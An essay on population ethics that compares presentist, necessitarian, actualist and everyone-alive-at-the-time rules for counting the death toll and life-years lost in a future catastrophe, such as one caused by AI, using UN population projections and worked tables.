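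Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, offers a reason to deny that a project aimed at the distant future gives each possible person a small chance of a benefit. Anyone who enjoys the project's good effects would not have been worse off without it, because they would never have existed.

Whether the project benefits the boy depends on whether we look at his prospects in 2026 or, once he exists, at what would have happened to him otherwise. Prospects seem the better guide for a government, which has to decide before anyone knows who will exist. But counting prospects means caring about an enormous number of possible people, almost none of whom will ever exist, and many people adopt a person-affecting view to avoid this.

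### The non-identity problem

The strict reading leads to the non-identity problem, in which a choice can seem wrong because of how future people will live, even though it is not worse for any of them. Parfit illustrates the problem with his example of Clare.

Singer applies the prior existence view to climate change. Suppose the present generation keeps burning cheap fuel, which is slightly better for people now and much worse for people a century or more later, whose lives are still worth living. Cutting emissions would have changed who met and had children with whom. Singer imagines leaving a document for the people of the twenty-third century, explaining that they wouldn't have been better off if we had cut emissions, because they wouldn't have existed. On the prior existence view, nothing is wrong with this, and Singer concludes that the view misses something vital.

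The problem is worse when the lives are terrible. Like a strict presentist, a strict necessitarian has to rank a future of terrible lives equal to a future of excellent ones if different people would live in each and present people fare the same in both. Arrhenius makes this objection to strict comparativism, which agrees with necessitarianism when there are only two options.

The rule could count contingent people when their lives are bad, much as asymmetrical presentism does for future people. Arrhenius answers with a case in which the worse future contains lives barely worth living. These lives aren't bad, so the amended rule still ranks that future equal to the excellent one. He also doubts that the usual argument for ignoring happy lives allows an exception for miserable ones. The argument is that existing can't be better for someone than not existing, because then not existing would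 be worse for a person who isn't there. The same reasoning implies that existing can't be worse for someone either.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a version that treats the suffering and happiness within a life differently. The suffering in a future life gives us a moral reason against creating it, even if the life is good overall, while its happiness can make creating it permissible but never required. We can therefore have a duty to choose a future in which different people suffer less. This can support a duty to limit climate change if the people in the warmer world would suffer more. It gives less reason to count the death of the boy of 2040, because he loses mostly happiness, and a life that ends quickly at six need not contain more suffering than one that lasts to eighty.

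Mogensen thinks people can accept much of what the problem implies. He imagines Hiroko, who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He assumes that blindness lowers welfare and agrees that waiting would be better, but he argues that she may have no obligation to wait. If her only alternative were to have no child, she would be free to have the blind child. She would also be free to have no child even if she could have a sighted one. He asks why, then, she must have the sighted child instead of the blind one.

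Mogensen acknowledges that permissions don't always combine like this. You may break a lunch date to save a life at great personal risk, and you may spend the afternoon playing video games rather than take that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. So he claims only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait needs to explain why. Even if he is right, his view doesn't justify the strict toll, because an estimate of how much good a project does is about which outcomes are better, and Mogensen agrees that the future with better lives is better.

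Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek respond in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) by suggesting that even people who find the prior existence view more plausible should allow for being wrong, by giving a possible future life perhaps 10% of the value of a similar present one. They think this would still often make reducing extinction risk highly cost-effective. At that weight, 74 billion possible people count for as much as the 7.4 billion in the strict toll for 2046. At the current birth rate, 74 billion people would be born in under 600 years, so later generations would again account for most of the value.

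### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that both ways of responding to the non-identity problem face difficulties. He begins with a choice between creating Amy, who would have a barely good life at welfare level 1, and creating Bobby, who would have a wonderful life at level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, and wide views require creating Bobby. Strict necessitarianism is narrow because neither child exists under both options. The loose reading is wide because one child will exist either way, and that child could be much happier.

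Against narrow views, Thornley adds a third option:

1. create Amy at 1
2. create Bobby at 100
3. create both of them at 10

If only options 1 and 3 were available, Amy would exist either way, and a strict necessitarian would have to choose option 3 for her sake. If only options 2 and 3 were available, he would have to choose option 2 for Bobby's sake. But when all three are available, neither child exists under every option, so neither counts and he may choose any option. He may create Amy with a welfare of 1 when she and Bobby could both have had 10. He may also cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life, which even the total view would forbid. Thornley finds both permissions implausible.

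A defender might say that option 1 is acceptable because option 3 harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley replies that this is a reason to choose option 2 but not option 1, in which Bobby doesn't exist.

Other narrow views permit only option 2. On these views, adding option 3, which it would be wrong to choose, makes option 1 wrong too. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. One reply is that adding option 3 means option 1 harms Amy, since she could have had 10. But switching to option 2 is an odd way to help Amy, because then she never exists.

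For wide views, Thornley splits the original choice in two. You first decide whether to create Amy, and later, once that decision is fixed, whether to create Bobby. On the loose necessitarian reading, you have no duty to create Bobby at the later stage, because nobody takes his place if he isn't created. So you may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. In a variant, one lever creates Amy, another prevents Bobby, and the two are tied together so that you must pull both or neither. Pulling both has the same effect as before, but the loose reading now forbids it, and it is hard to believe that tying the levers together makes it wrong.

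The philosopher Olle Risberg suggests that the rope matters because it removes two options, creating both children and creating neither. A loose necessitarian should welcome this reply, since once you can create neither child, no child will exist whatever you do. But Thornley points out that if you have four buttons, for Amy, Bobby, both and neither, the loose reading allows you to press the button for Amy alone, even though the button for Bobby is right next to it. The loose reading therefore does little to help someone who adopted it to avoid this choice.

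A wide view could instead forbid the whole sequence, so that having created Amy, you must create Bobby. Some philosophers think people should stick to a plan that was acceptable as a whole, even when a later step seems optional on its own. Thornley objects that your past choice makes no difference to either of them, because Amy already exists by this stage and Bobby's life would be the same whatever you did earlier. The view would also make it harder to advise a friend who is thinking of having a child, because you would have to ask whether she had ever turned down the chance to have a happier one. If she had, she would not be allowed to have this child.

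## Actualism: counting everyone who actually lives

Actualism counts everyone who actually exists or will exist, even people such as Chloe who exist only because of somebody's choice. If the catastrophe happens in 2046, the actualist death toll is about 9 billion, the whole population that year.

### Actual people and possible people

The logician W. V. Quine stated the idea in 1978 to explain how we can favour limiting the population and still have to protect the environment for later generations. He suggested respecting the interests of people not yet born, "but only of future actual people." People who will live have an interest in clean air, but those who never live because the population stayed small have no interests to respect.

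Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, calls this the Actual-Population Restriction. He finds much the same view in work by Mary Anne Warren, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, Elizabeth Harman, Josh Parsons and Daniel Cohen. Some of them were writing about abortion, where it matters what we owe to a fetus that may never become a person. According to Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Harman argues that a fetus has moral status if and only if it actually develops into a person.

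Warren (1977), in *Do potential people have moral rights?*, reserves "potential person" for something that already exists and could develop into a person. She notes that people of the twenty-fifth century are potential people only in a looser sense, and that they will live only if humanity avoids various catastrophes. The child of 2040 is more like them than like a fetus, but an actualist still counts him as long as he will live.

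Actualism handles cases that are a problem for presentism. A bomb with a thousand-year timer kills people who exist when it goes off, so an actualist can condemn planting it without giving any weight to people who never live. The difficulty with actualism is that our choices help determine who actually lives.

### Creating somebody who will be miserable

Spencer imagines that we can create a person, Misery, whose life is sure to be miserable, and that the choice affects nobody else. It seems clear that we must not create her. If we could instead create Joy, whose life is sure to be happy, we seem free not to create her. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreative asymmetry.

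To apply actualism here, we have to compare living with never existing. Assume for now, as Spencer does, that a happy life is better for a person than never existing and that a miserable life is worse. In *Voices From Another World* (2007), the philosopher Caspar Hare distinguishes two ways of applying the rule.

- **Strong actualism** judges every option by how it would affect the people who actually exist, given what you in fact do.
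- **Weak actualism** judges each option by how it would affect the people who would exist if you chose that option.

Suppose you don't create Misery. Creating her would have made no actual person worse off, so a strong actualist has to say that you were free to do it. But if you do create her, she is an actual person with a terrible life, and you have acted wrongly. So you are permitted to create her only if you don't. Spencer calls this an elusive permission.

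The problem gets worse if you must create either Misery or somebody equally miserable. Whichever of them you create, a strong actualist says that you should have created the other. Hare observes that you would know before deciding that you were going to act wrongly. Gustafsson points out that this differs from an ordinary moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, because here the option you take is wrong but the other is permissible.

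Weak actualists avoid elusive permissions. They forbid creating Misery whether or not you do it, because it is bad for the person who would then exist. But when you have to create one of two equally miserable people, they forbid both options. Gustafsson adds that weak actualism violates some compelling principles about how obligations relate to one another.

### A programme that is right only once it is done

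The same structure can arise with AI safety. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system will leave everyone infertile from 2030, without shortening anybody's life, unless governments pay for an enormous repair programme. About 8 billion people will exist either way. Suppose also that they would lose more from the programme, through taxes and lost output, than they would gain from having young people around in their old age. The net loss is equivalent to one good month each, or about 0.7 billion years in total. If governments carry out the programme, 100 billion more people will be born over the following centuries and live for 70 good years each, for a total of 7 trillion years.

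If governments carry out the programme, those 100 billion people are actual, and their gain is about ten thousand times the loss. A strong actualist concludes that the governments were required to carry it out. If governments don't carry it out, the 100 billion never exist, so the programme would only have made actual people worse off, and the governments were right to refuse. On this view, governments act rightly whichever option they choose. If the programme would have made actual people no worse off on balance, refusing would be merely permissible, as with Joy.

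A weak actualist permits both options, because each is best for the people who would exist if governments chose it. Cohen (2020), in *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry*, proposes that people who don't know which world is actual should maximise the expected permissibility of their choice by the standards of the actual world. This explains why we shouldn't create a miserable child, since if we did, we could expect actual people to be worse off than they might have been. But it doesn't settle the choice about the fertility programme, because whichever option governments choose, they can expect actual people to do as well as they could have done.

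Actualism gives little help to a minister who hasn't decided yet. Spencer quotes Broome, who finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does." Spencer also discusses an objection by the philosopher Krister Bykvist. You have to know what you are going to do before you can find out what such a theory requires, and if you already know that, there is no point in deliberating.

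Spencer replies that deliberation can still rule out every option that would be wrong if you chose it. You then have to pick from what remains, like the donkey between two bales of hay in the old puzzle. He also thinks other permissions depend on what we do. Suppose you could adopt either of two children, and the second would benefit slightly more. If parents may favour their own child, adopting the first is permissible if you do it, but it would not have been permissible if you had adopted the second.

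This may be good enough for a couple deciding whether to adopt, but somebody who ranks projects by how much good they do needs one figure for each project before she decides. The fertility programme has two, 7 trillion years if she funds it and minus 0.7 billion years if she doesn't.

Ordinary policies raise the problem too, because they change who is born. Whether the government funds the $900 million project or keeps the money, billions of later people will exist only because of that choice. In Spencer's smaller example, you choose between creating Joy and creating Lesserjoy, who would be happy but less so. Strong actualism implies that you are obligated to create whichever one you actually create.

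Spencer accepts this. He says that if you have created Lesserjoy, you should be glad you did and shouldn't wish you had created Joy instead. He also doubts that you must create Joy, for much the same reason that Mogensen doubts that Hiroko must wait. Parents do feel this kind of gladness about their children, but if every government can be glad of whatever it did, its gladness isn't evidence that it chose well.

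### Stable actualism

Spencer's own view, stable actualism, keeps the verdict about Joy and removes elusive permissions. An option must be at least as good as any other for the people who actually exist, and also at least as good as any other for the people who would exist if you chose it. If any options pass both tests, exactly those options are permissible. If you don't create Misery, creating her passes the first test, because no actual person would be worse off, but it fails the second.

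The extra test might look like a patch, so Spencer argues for it from three premises:

1. If some fact makes an option permissible, that fact would still hold if you chose the option.
2. Whenever the fact holds, the option is permissible.
3. Every elusive permission depends on some fact that makes the option permissible.

It follows that there are no elusive permissions, because the fact behind any permission would still hold if you used the permission. Spencer supports the first premise, which is the controversial one, with an example about belief. Perhaps you have always been honest, which suggests that you would make a good politician. But if you came to believe that you would, your belief would be strong evidence that you wouldn't. It seems that you aren't permitted to believe it, even though your present evidence supports it, because that support would vanish as soon as you believed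 it.

A critic like Broome can accept this argument and still object to the permissions that Spencer keeps. Spencer answers that a permission is useless if it disappears when you act on it, but that nothing is wrong with a permission that would have disappeared if you had done something else.

| Choice | Strong actualism | Weak actualism | Stable actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create Joy or nobody | If you create her, you had to; if not, either was fine | Either is fine | Same as strong |
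| Create Misery or nobody | If you create her, you shouldn't have; if not, either was fine | Don't create her | Don't create her |
| Create Misery or somebody equally miserable | You should have created the other one | Both are wrong | No verdict |
| Carry out the fertility programme or not | You had to do whatever you did | Either is fine | Same as strong |

Spencer suggests two ways to fill the gap in the third row. On a hardline version, both options are wrong. On a milder version, you should minimise regret, which is how much better the best alternative would be than your option for the people who would exist if you chose your option. If Misery's welfare would be −10 and her rival's −20, and never existing counts as zero, the regrets are 10 and 20, so you should create Misery. The forum essay *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* reaches the same answer by asking which of the two would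 mind more.

Much of the case for stable actualism is that it can explain the asymmetry, so it matters whether people accept the asymmetry. *The Parent Trap* (2025) cites an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants reported intuitions contrary to it, and a reply by Jonas Aaron, who argues that the experiment wasn't a proper test.

Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, thinks that actualism fails however we apply it. Her main example, which she calls Addition Plus, has three options:

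| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | does not exist |
| 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Option 1 looks acceptable, but option 2 looks wrong because the second person gets almost nothing when she could have had 5. But if you choose option 1, only the first person exists, and he would have been slightly better off under option 2, so strong and weak actualists both have to condemn option 1. They can't defend it by saying that the only way to give him 11 is to treat somebody else badly, because under option 1 that other person never exists. Roberts concludes that merely possible people have moral status.

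Spencer replies that the example depends partly on the value of equality, which he sets aside. He adds that if option 3 is better than option 2 for the people who exist in both, his regret-minimising version requires option 3, whichever option you choose. That protects the second person, but it also means you must create her and halve the first person's welfare, which is strange for a view meant for people who are neutral about making happy people.

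The repair also does not change the result for the fertility programme. Whether governments carry it out or refuse, their choice passes both tests.

### Gustafsson's problem with choices in stages

Gustafsson objects to actualism by combining it with utilitarianism and considering two choices in a row. His objection doesn't rely on the oddity of verdicts that vary with the choice. To put his numbers into a story, suppose a couple with a daughter, Alice, are deciding whether to have a son, Bob. If they have him, they will then choose between a city that suits Bob and a village that suits Alice.

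| What the parents do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Have no second child | 3 | does not exist |
| Have Bob and move to the city | 2 | 5 |
| Have Bob and move to the village | 4 | 1 |

The parents won't in fact have Bob, and they know that if they did, they would choose the city. The argument goes as follows.

1. If Bob were born, both children would be actual. Their total welfare is 7 in the city and 5 in the village, so the parents ought to choose the city.
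2. As things are, only Alice is actual. Having Bob would lead to the city and reduce her welfare from 3 to 2, so the parents ought not to have him.
3. So Alice ends up with 3. If the parents had had Bob and chosen the village, she would have had 4.

The parents do everything the theory requires, and the only person whose interests count is worse off than if the parents had made the opposite choice each time.

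Under actualism, Bob's interests can't justify leaving Alice with less, because Bob never exists. An actualist may still feel that the village would be unfair to him.

The parents could instead choose the best complete plan, whether or not they would stick to it. Since only Alice counts at the start, the best plan is to have Bob and move to the village, so they ought to have him. Once he is born, he counts too, so they ought to choose the city. Alice gets 2, which is even worse for her than having no brother.

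They could also keep counting only Alice even when they imagine Bob's life. Gustafsson doubts that anyone could apply the theory this way once Bob existed. He also shows that it can permit making Bob worse off when this helps nobody.

In another of Gustafsson's cases, the theory recommends an outcome that is worse than another with the same people. Suppose the parents can stay at home, where Alice gets 2, or take a job abroad. Abroad, she gets 3 if she remains an only child. If they have Bob there, she gets 1 and he gets 7. They know that if they went, they would have Bob, which would be right under the theory because the total would be 8 instead of 3. Alice would then get 1 instead of the 2 she gets at home, so under the theory they ought to stay. She ends up with 2 when she could have had 3, and Bob exists in neither case.

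This version assumes that existing is better for Bob than never existing. If it isn't, having him abroad only harms Alice, so parents who followed the theory would take the job and stop at one child. The city and village example doesn't need this assumption, because once Bob is born he exists wherever they live. That example is a serious objection to using actualism to guide a series of decisions, but an analyst who only wants to know how many people a catastrophe would kill can set it aside.

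### Counting everyone alive at the time

For that purpose, most people would use a simpler rule and count everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. An engineer estimating how many people a dam failure in 2046 would kill counts everyone who will be in the valley, regardless of when they were born or whether their parents would have met under a different government. This everyone-alive-at-the-time rule requires no theory about which people matter, and it gives a toll of N(T).

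If the catastrophe happens in 2046, the everyone-alive-at-the-time rule and actualism both give 9 billion, and neither counts the girl who would have been born in 2060. If the safety project succeeds, she is born, and she and her descendants are as actual as anyone else. An actualist then has to ask whether the project was good for them, while the other rule still leaves them out because they weren't alive in 2046.

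In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who, on one estimate, could ever be born. If existing is a benefit, an actualist has to credit a successful project with the lives of everyone who owes their existence to it. Looking back on a success, she therefore agrees closely with the total view, but looking back on a failure, she counts only the 9 billion dead. She needs a further premise to stay near-termist in both cases.

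### Is existing better than never existing?

She could deny that existing is better for a person than never existing. Then neither the girl of 2060 nor anyone born after her gains anything from being born. Broome defends this view by arguing that never existing can't be worse for a person who isn't there. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, thinks this is probably the most popular view, although he has defended the opposite.

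Spencer answers Broome with a comparison to preferences. Somebody whose life is awful can prefer never to have existed, even though she would have had no preferences if she hadn't. In the same way, her life can be worse for her than nonexistence, even though nonexistence would not have been better for her if she had never lived. In his earlier paper on the person-affecting restriction, Arrhenius suggests another way to make sense of the comparison, which is to ask what a guardian angel who cared only about her would choose for her. The angel would presumably choose a happy life over none and no life over a miserable one. Arrhenius admits that this may not capture everything we ordinarily mean by "better for".

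Suppose the near-termist sides with Broome anyway. His argument removes later generations, but it equally removes the objection to creating Misery.

It also casts doubt on counting the child of 2040. He would almost certainly never have existed if the government had funded the project, so on Broome's premise the project would have done nothing for him. It would have helped only the people who would exist either way, so the toll returns to the strict necessitarian figure of about 7.4 billion.

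The near-termist can reply that she is comparing the catastrophe with a world that is the same until the last moment, when the catastrophe fails to happen. In that world the boy lives to eighty, so the catastrophe is very bad for him, as it is for all 9 billion. This is a good measure of how bad the catastrophe is. But when she multiplies 9 billion by the drop in risk, she treats the result as the value of the project, and the project wouldn't have given the boy those extra years. To justify this, she has to say, like a loose necessitarian, that it doesn't matter which children the project saves. That may well be true, but actualism doesn't imply it.

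Accepting that existence can be a benefit doesn't solve actualism's problems either. Arrhenius compares a future in which everybody has an excellent life with one that adds many hellish lives. If the excellent future comes about, it isn't better for anyone who actually lives, because the people who would have suffered never exist. He discusses a revision by the philosopher Nils Holtug, on which one outcome can be better than another if it would be better for somebody who would exist in either outcome. This correctly makes the excellent future better, but it does so by counting merely possible people, so the girl of 2060 also counts as a reason for survival even if the catastrophe happens.

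The near-termist could ignore effects after some date instead of taking a side about existence. The date can't be 2046, because all the years of life lost to the catastrophe come after it. If it is 2100, then at about 130 million births a year, preventing the catastrophe adds roughly 7 billion people born between 2047 and 2100, nearly as many as it would have killed. To get 9 billion, she has to exclude people by when they are born and count the whole lives of everyone else, which is the everyone-alive-at-the-time rule. The practical reasons for setting later generations aside may support this rule, but they don't show that a girl born in 2060 matters less than a boy born in 2040.

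### Improving the distant future instead of preventing extinction

Even if actualists leave out the benefit of existing, they still have to care about the distant future, because an enormous number of people will live if humanity survives, and how well their lives go matters. *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* argues that reasons to prevent extinction are weaker for an actualist than on the total view, because people who never come to exist won't mind. A participant in a *Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further. The participant agrees that preventing extinction benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, but argues that improving the lives of future beings should come first, because far more beings will have their welfare at stake if humanity survives.

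Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project lowers the risk of the 2046 catastrophe by one in ten thousand. It averts 900,000 deaths in expectation, which is 36 million years of life at 40 years each. Another project has a one-in-a-billion chance of improving 10¹⁷ future lives by the equivalent of one good year each, if humanity survives. If survival is 99% likely, the second project is worth about 99 million years, more than the first, even though the calculation gives no credit for creating anyone.

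The argument works only if something we do now can affect people's lives for an extremely long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is possible without an existential catastrophe, because values, institutions and distributions of power might become locked in during the coming century. Another participant in the forum discussion is pessimistic about how much anyone can do to improve the futures in which humanity survives. This matters to the comparison above, because the first project would come out ahead if the chance were one in ten billion instead of one in a billion.

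The argument also faces the non-identity problem, because any project able to reshape the distant future would change who lives in it. Hare may offer a way around this. He thinks it sometimes matters what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. Someone who accepts this can prefer the better future and still see no value in adding people. But it requires giving weight to people who never live, which actualists set out to avoid.

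Longtermists, who put great weight on the far future, have shifted their priorities in this direction, though perhaps for other reasons. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that they seem to pay more attention than before to risks from AI other than extinction. The possible causes she mentions are better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress, worries about American government, and social influences within the movement. She hasn't seen much discussion that appeals to the very long run to explain the change.

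## What each rule counts, by date and kind of catastrophe

The examples so far used round numbers and a single date, 2046. The tables below use real population projections to show how far the rules diverge at other dates. In each table, someone makes the choice in mid-2026, and the catastrophe kills everyone on Earth in the middle of the year shown.

### The death toll at four dates

The projections come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship edition. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports its figures as 8.30 billion people in July 2026, just over 9 billion in 2037 and 10 billion in 2058. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Interpolating between these points gives N(T), the total population at date T.

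B(T), the people born after mid-2026, will be the children under ten in 2036. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu 2024) tabulates the UN's age groups and gives 1,283 million children under ten in 2030 and 1,316 million in 2050, so there should be about 1.3 billion in 2036. The presentist toll is then 9.0 − 1.3 = 7.7 billion. About 64 million people die each year, and most of those who die in the next decade are alive today, so roughly 0.6 billion of today's 8.3 billion people will have died by 2036, which also leaves 7.7 billion.

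For 2076, it is easier to count the survivors of today's population directly, because they will be everyone aged about 50 or older. The UN expects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over by the late 2070s. Those aged 50 to 64 in 2076 will come from the roughly 2.0 billion people who are under 15 today, and if 89% of them survive, they add 1.8 billion. S(2076) is therefore about 4.0 billion, and the remaining 6.2 billion people alive in 2076 will have been born after 2026.

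The strict necessitarian toll is S(T) plus 0.4 billion, assuming, as before, that the effects of the choice take five years to reach all parents. The loose toll equals N(T), as long as the choice hardly changes how many people are alive and no available option might end humanity sooner.

| Date | Presentist | Strict necessitarian | Loose necessitarian | Everyone alive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
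| 2030 | 8.1 billion | 8.5 billion | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 2036 | 7.7 billion | 8.1 billion | 9.0 billion | 9.0 billion |
| 2050 | 6.5 billion | 6.9 billion | 9.6 billion | 9.6 billion |
| 2076 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 10.2 billion | 10.2 billion |

If the catastrophe happens, the actualist toll equals the figure in the last column. The same method gives about 6.8 billion survivors from the present population in 2046, out of 9.4 billion people in all, so the gap is a little larger than the round numbers of 7 and 9 billion suggested.

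Under the presentist rule, extinction in 2076 would kill about half as many people who count as extinction in 2030, while under the everyone-alive rule it would kill more than in 2030. The strict necessitarian count stays close to the presentist count throughout, differing by only 0.4 billion people. By 2076 the two readings of necessitarianism differ by 5.8 billion deaths, so a writer who claims to count "people who will exist anyway" needs to explain which reading is meant.

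Errors in the projections mostly affect the last two columns. Everyone in S(T) has already been born, so a mistake about future birth rates does not change the presentist toll. The UN's projection for 2100 is about 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier, mainly because birth rates in some large countries fell faster than it expected. A Russian news report, APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, says that the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and the doctoral student Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak than the UN does, of around 9 billion by 2056. If they are right, the everyone-alive toll for 2050 falls from 9.6 billion to about 9 billion, while the presentist toll stays at 6.5 billion. But the UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to the large number of young people already alive, so its figures for the next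 few decades are fairly reliable.

### Counting years of life instead of deaths

The gap is much wider in life-years, because the people whom presentism leaves out are the youngest. Take 2076 first. Suppose that people aged 50 to 64 would have lived another 26 years on average, and people aged 65 or over another 12. These are rough assumptions, but they fit a world in which life expectancy at birth has risen from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, as the UN expects, and then keeps rising slowly. The present survivors lose:

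(1.8 billion × 26) + (2.2 billion × 12) = 73 billion years

The presentist rule counts about 73 billion lost years, or about 18 for each person alive in 2026 who is still living in 2076. The 6.2 billion people born since 2026 have an average age of about 25. If they would have lived to 80, they lose 55 years each, or 341 billion years in total. The everyone-alive rule counts both groups, for a total of 414 billion years. The strict necessitarian rule counts the presentist group and, of those born since 2026, only the 0.4 billion who would have been born either way. These people are in their late forties by 2076 and lose about 13 billion years, which brings the total under this rule to 86 billion.

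For a catastrophe in 2076, counting everyone alive at the time gives about two and a half times as many deaths as the presentist rule, and nearly six times as many life-years lost.

The presentist figure for 2050 can be worked out from the one for 2076. Between those dates, the number of present people still alive falls from 6.5 billion to 4.0 billion, an average of about 5.25 billion, so they live about 137 billion years over the 26 years. A catastrophe in 2050 would take away those years and the 73 billion they would have lived after 2076, for a total of 210 billion. The same step gives the presentist figures for 2036 and 2030. For people born between now and the catastrophe, the calculation again assumes that each would have lived to 80.

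| Date | Presentist | Strict necessitarian | Everyone alive at the time | Everyone ÷ presentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 360 billion years | 390 billion years | 400 billion years | 1.1 |
| 2036 | 310 billion years | 340 billion years | 410 billion years | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 210 billion years | 230 billion years | 420 billion years | 2.0 |
| 2076 | 70 billion years | 90 billion years | 410 billion years | 5.7 |

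Applied to 2026, the method gives an average of 47 remaining years for people alive today, compared with the 32.5 years that Lewis called naive. The total for everyone alive at each date barely changes, because the population grows but also gets older. The presentist total falls by four fifths, because fewer of the people alive today remain and they have less time left.

If everyone alive in 2076 could expect ten more years than these figures assume, the presentist total would rise to 113 billion and the everyone-alive total to 516 billion, somewhat reducing the ratio between them to about four and a half.

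If the catastrophe would come in 2076, the $900 million safety project from the earlier examples averts an expected 400,000 deaths under the presentist rule, at $2,250 each, and 1,020,000 under the everyone-alive rule, at about $880 each. The cost per life-year is about $120 under the presentist rule and about $22 under the everyone-alive rule. A health programme that costs $50 per life-year is therefore more cost-effective than the project under the presentist rule, but less cost-effective under the everyone-alive rule.

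### Do the late dates matter?

The choice of rule makes little difference if the catastrophe comes in 2030. Counting everyone alive at that point gives a toll only 6% higher than the presentist one in deaths, and about 11% higher in life-years.

Some forecasters expect powerful AI about that soon. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast that an automated coder, an AI system that could take over the programming at a leading AI company, will arrive around the end of this decade. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report gave a later median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The survey defined AGI strictly, requiring it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical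 occupation.

These dates are for capabilities, not catastrophes. A system that can write software in 2030 might cause a disaster that year, decades later, or never. A forecast of AGI in 2050 doesn't rule out an earlier catastrophe, because a system could do enormous damage without being better than most professionals at everything.

An analyst who is unsure of the date should take a weighted average. Suppose she thinks that if AI kills everyone, there is a 50% chance that it happens in 2030, 30% in 2036 and 20% in 2050. Her expected toll is 7.7 billion on the presentist rule and 8.9 billion on the everyone-alive rule, about 16% more. In life-years the difference is about 29%. The choice of rule therefore has little effect on the estimate if she expects the catastrophe soon, but it matters much more if she puts most of the risk after 2050, especially if the estimate is in life-years.

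### When the catastrophe kills only some people

An AI system might help someone release a pandemic or start a war that kills a fraction f of the population. If people of every age die at the same rate, the presentist toll is f × S(T) and the everyone-alive toll is f × N(T). For example, a sudden catastrophe that kills 10% of the world in 2050 has a presentist toll of 0.65 billion and an everyone-alive toll of 0.96 billion. The ratio between the two tolls is the same as for extinction.

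Real disasters rarely strike all ages equally. Famine is especially dangerous for small children, for example, whereas Covid killed mostly older people. If f_S is the death rate among present survivors and f_B the rate among people born in between, then:

- presentist toll = f_S × S(T)
- everyone-alive toll = f_S × S(T) + f_B × B(T)

In 2050, the dividing line is at about age 24. The next table compares three disasters that year with almost the same death toll.

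| Who dies in 2050 | Death rate, over 24 | Death rate, under 24 | Presentist toll | Everyone-alive toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages equally | 10% | 10% | 0.65 billion | 0.96 billion |
| Mostly the young | 5% | 20% | 0.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Mostly older people | 14% | 1% | 0.91 billion | 0.94 billion |

A presentist in 2026 must count the disaster that kills mostly older people as nearly three times as bad as the one that kills mostly the young. Under the everyone-alive rule, the two are about equally bad when measured by deaths, but the disaster among the young is much worse when measured by life-years. People over 24 in 2050 have about 32 years left on average, and people under 24 have about 68. The disaster among the young therefore takes about 53 billion years of life, and the other takes about 31 billion, or less if it kills mainly the oldest.

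So even an analyst who doesn't care about the exact size of the toll may have to choose a rule, because the choice can change which danger she should work on. A government that had prepared well for the disease of the old and badly for the famine would struggle to justify this to parents in 2050, because its only explanation would be that their children had not been born when it drew up the budget.

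The strict necessitarian's ranking is close to the presentist's. Nearly everyone he counts but the presentist doesn't will be between 18 and 24 in 2050, so if the famine kills mostly children under five, he counts almost none of those children.

### When the catastrophe lasts for years

The everyone-alive rule is clear enough for an explosion, but a famine or a war has no single moment at which to count who is alive.

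Suppose a war fought with AI systems destroys ports, power stations and fertilizer plants in 2036, causing a ten-year global famine. A girl conceived in 2039 starves in 2043, aged three. A rule that counts only people alive in 2036 would leave her out, although the famine killed her. The natural fix is to count everyone who dies because of the catastrophe, whenever they were born.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the war and the famine kill an extra 2% of the population each year, and births fall from 130 million a year to 90 million. The population averages a little over 8.2 billion during the decade, so about 1.65 billion people die early and 0.4 billion fewer are born. If the girl's death rate is the same as everybody else's, the numbers for a choice made in 2026 divide as follows.

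| Group | Number | Presentist | Strict necessitarian | Loose necessitarian | Actualist, if it happens | Repaired everyone-alive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed, alive in 2026 | 1.33 billion | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Killed, born between 2026 and the start | 0.24 billion | no | about a third | counts | counts | counts |
| Killed, born after the start | 0.08 billion | no | no | counts | counts | counts |
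| Never born because of it | 0.40 billion | no | no | no | no | no |

Children born during the famine are a small part of the toll because there are few of them in the early years. If they died at three times the general rate, as they might, the third row would grow to over 0.2 billion. A longer famine would also increase it. After fifty years, most of the victims could be people born during the famine, and a presentist in 2026 would count none of them.

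The strict necessitarian doesn't count the girl because she would not have existed without the war. Her parents may, for example, have met in a queue for food.

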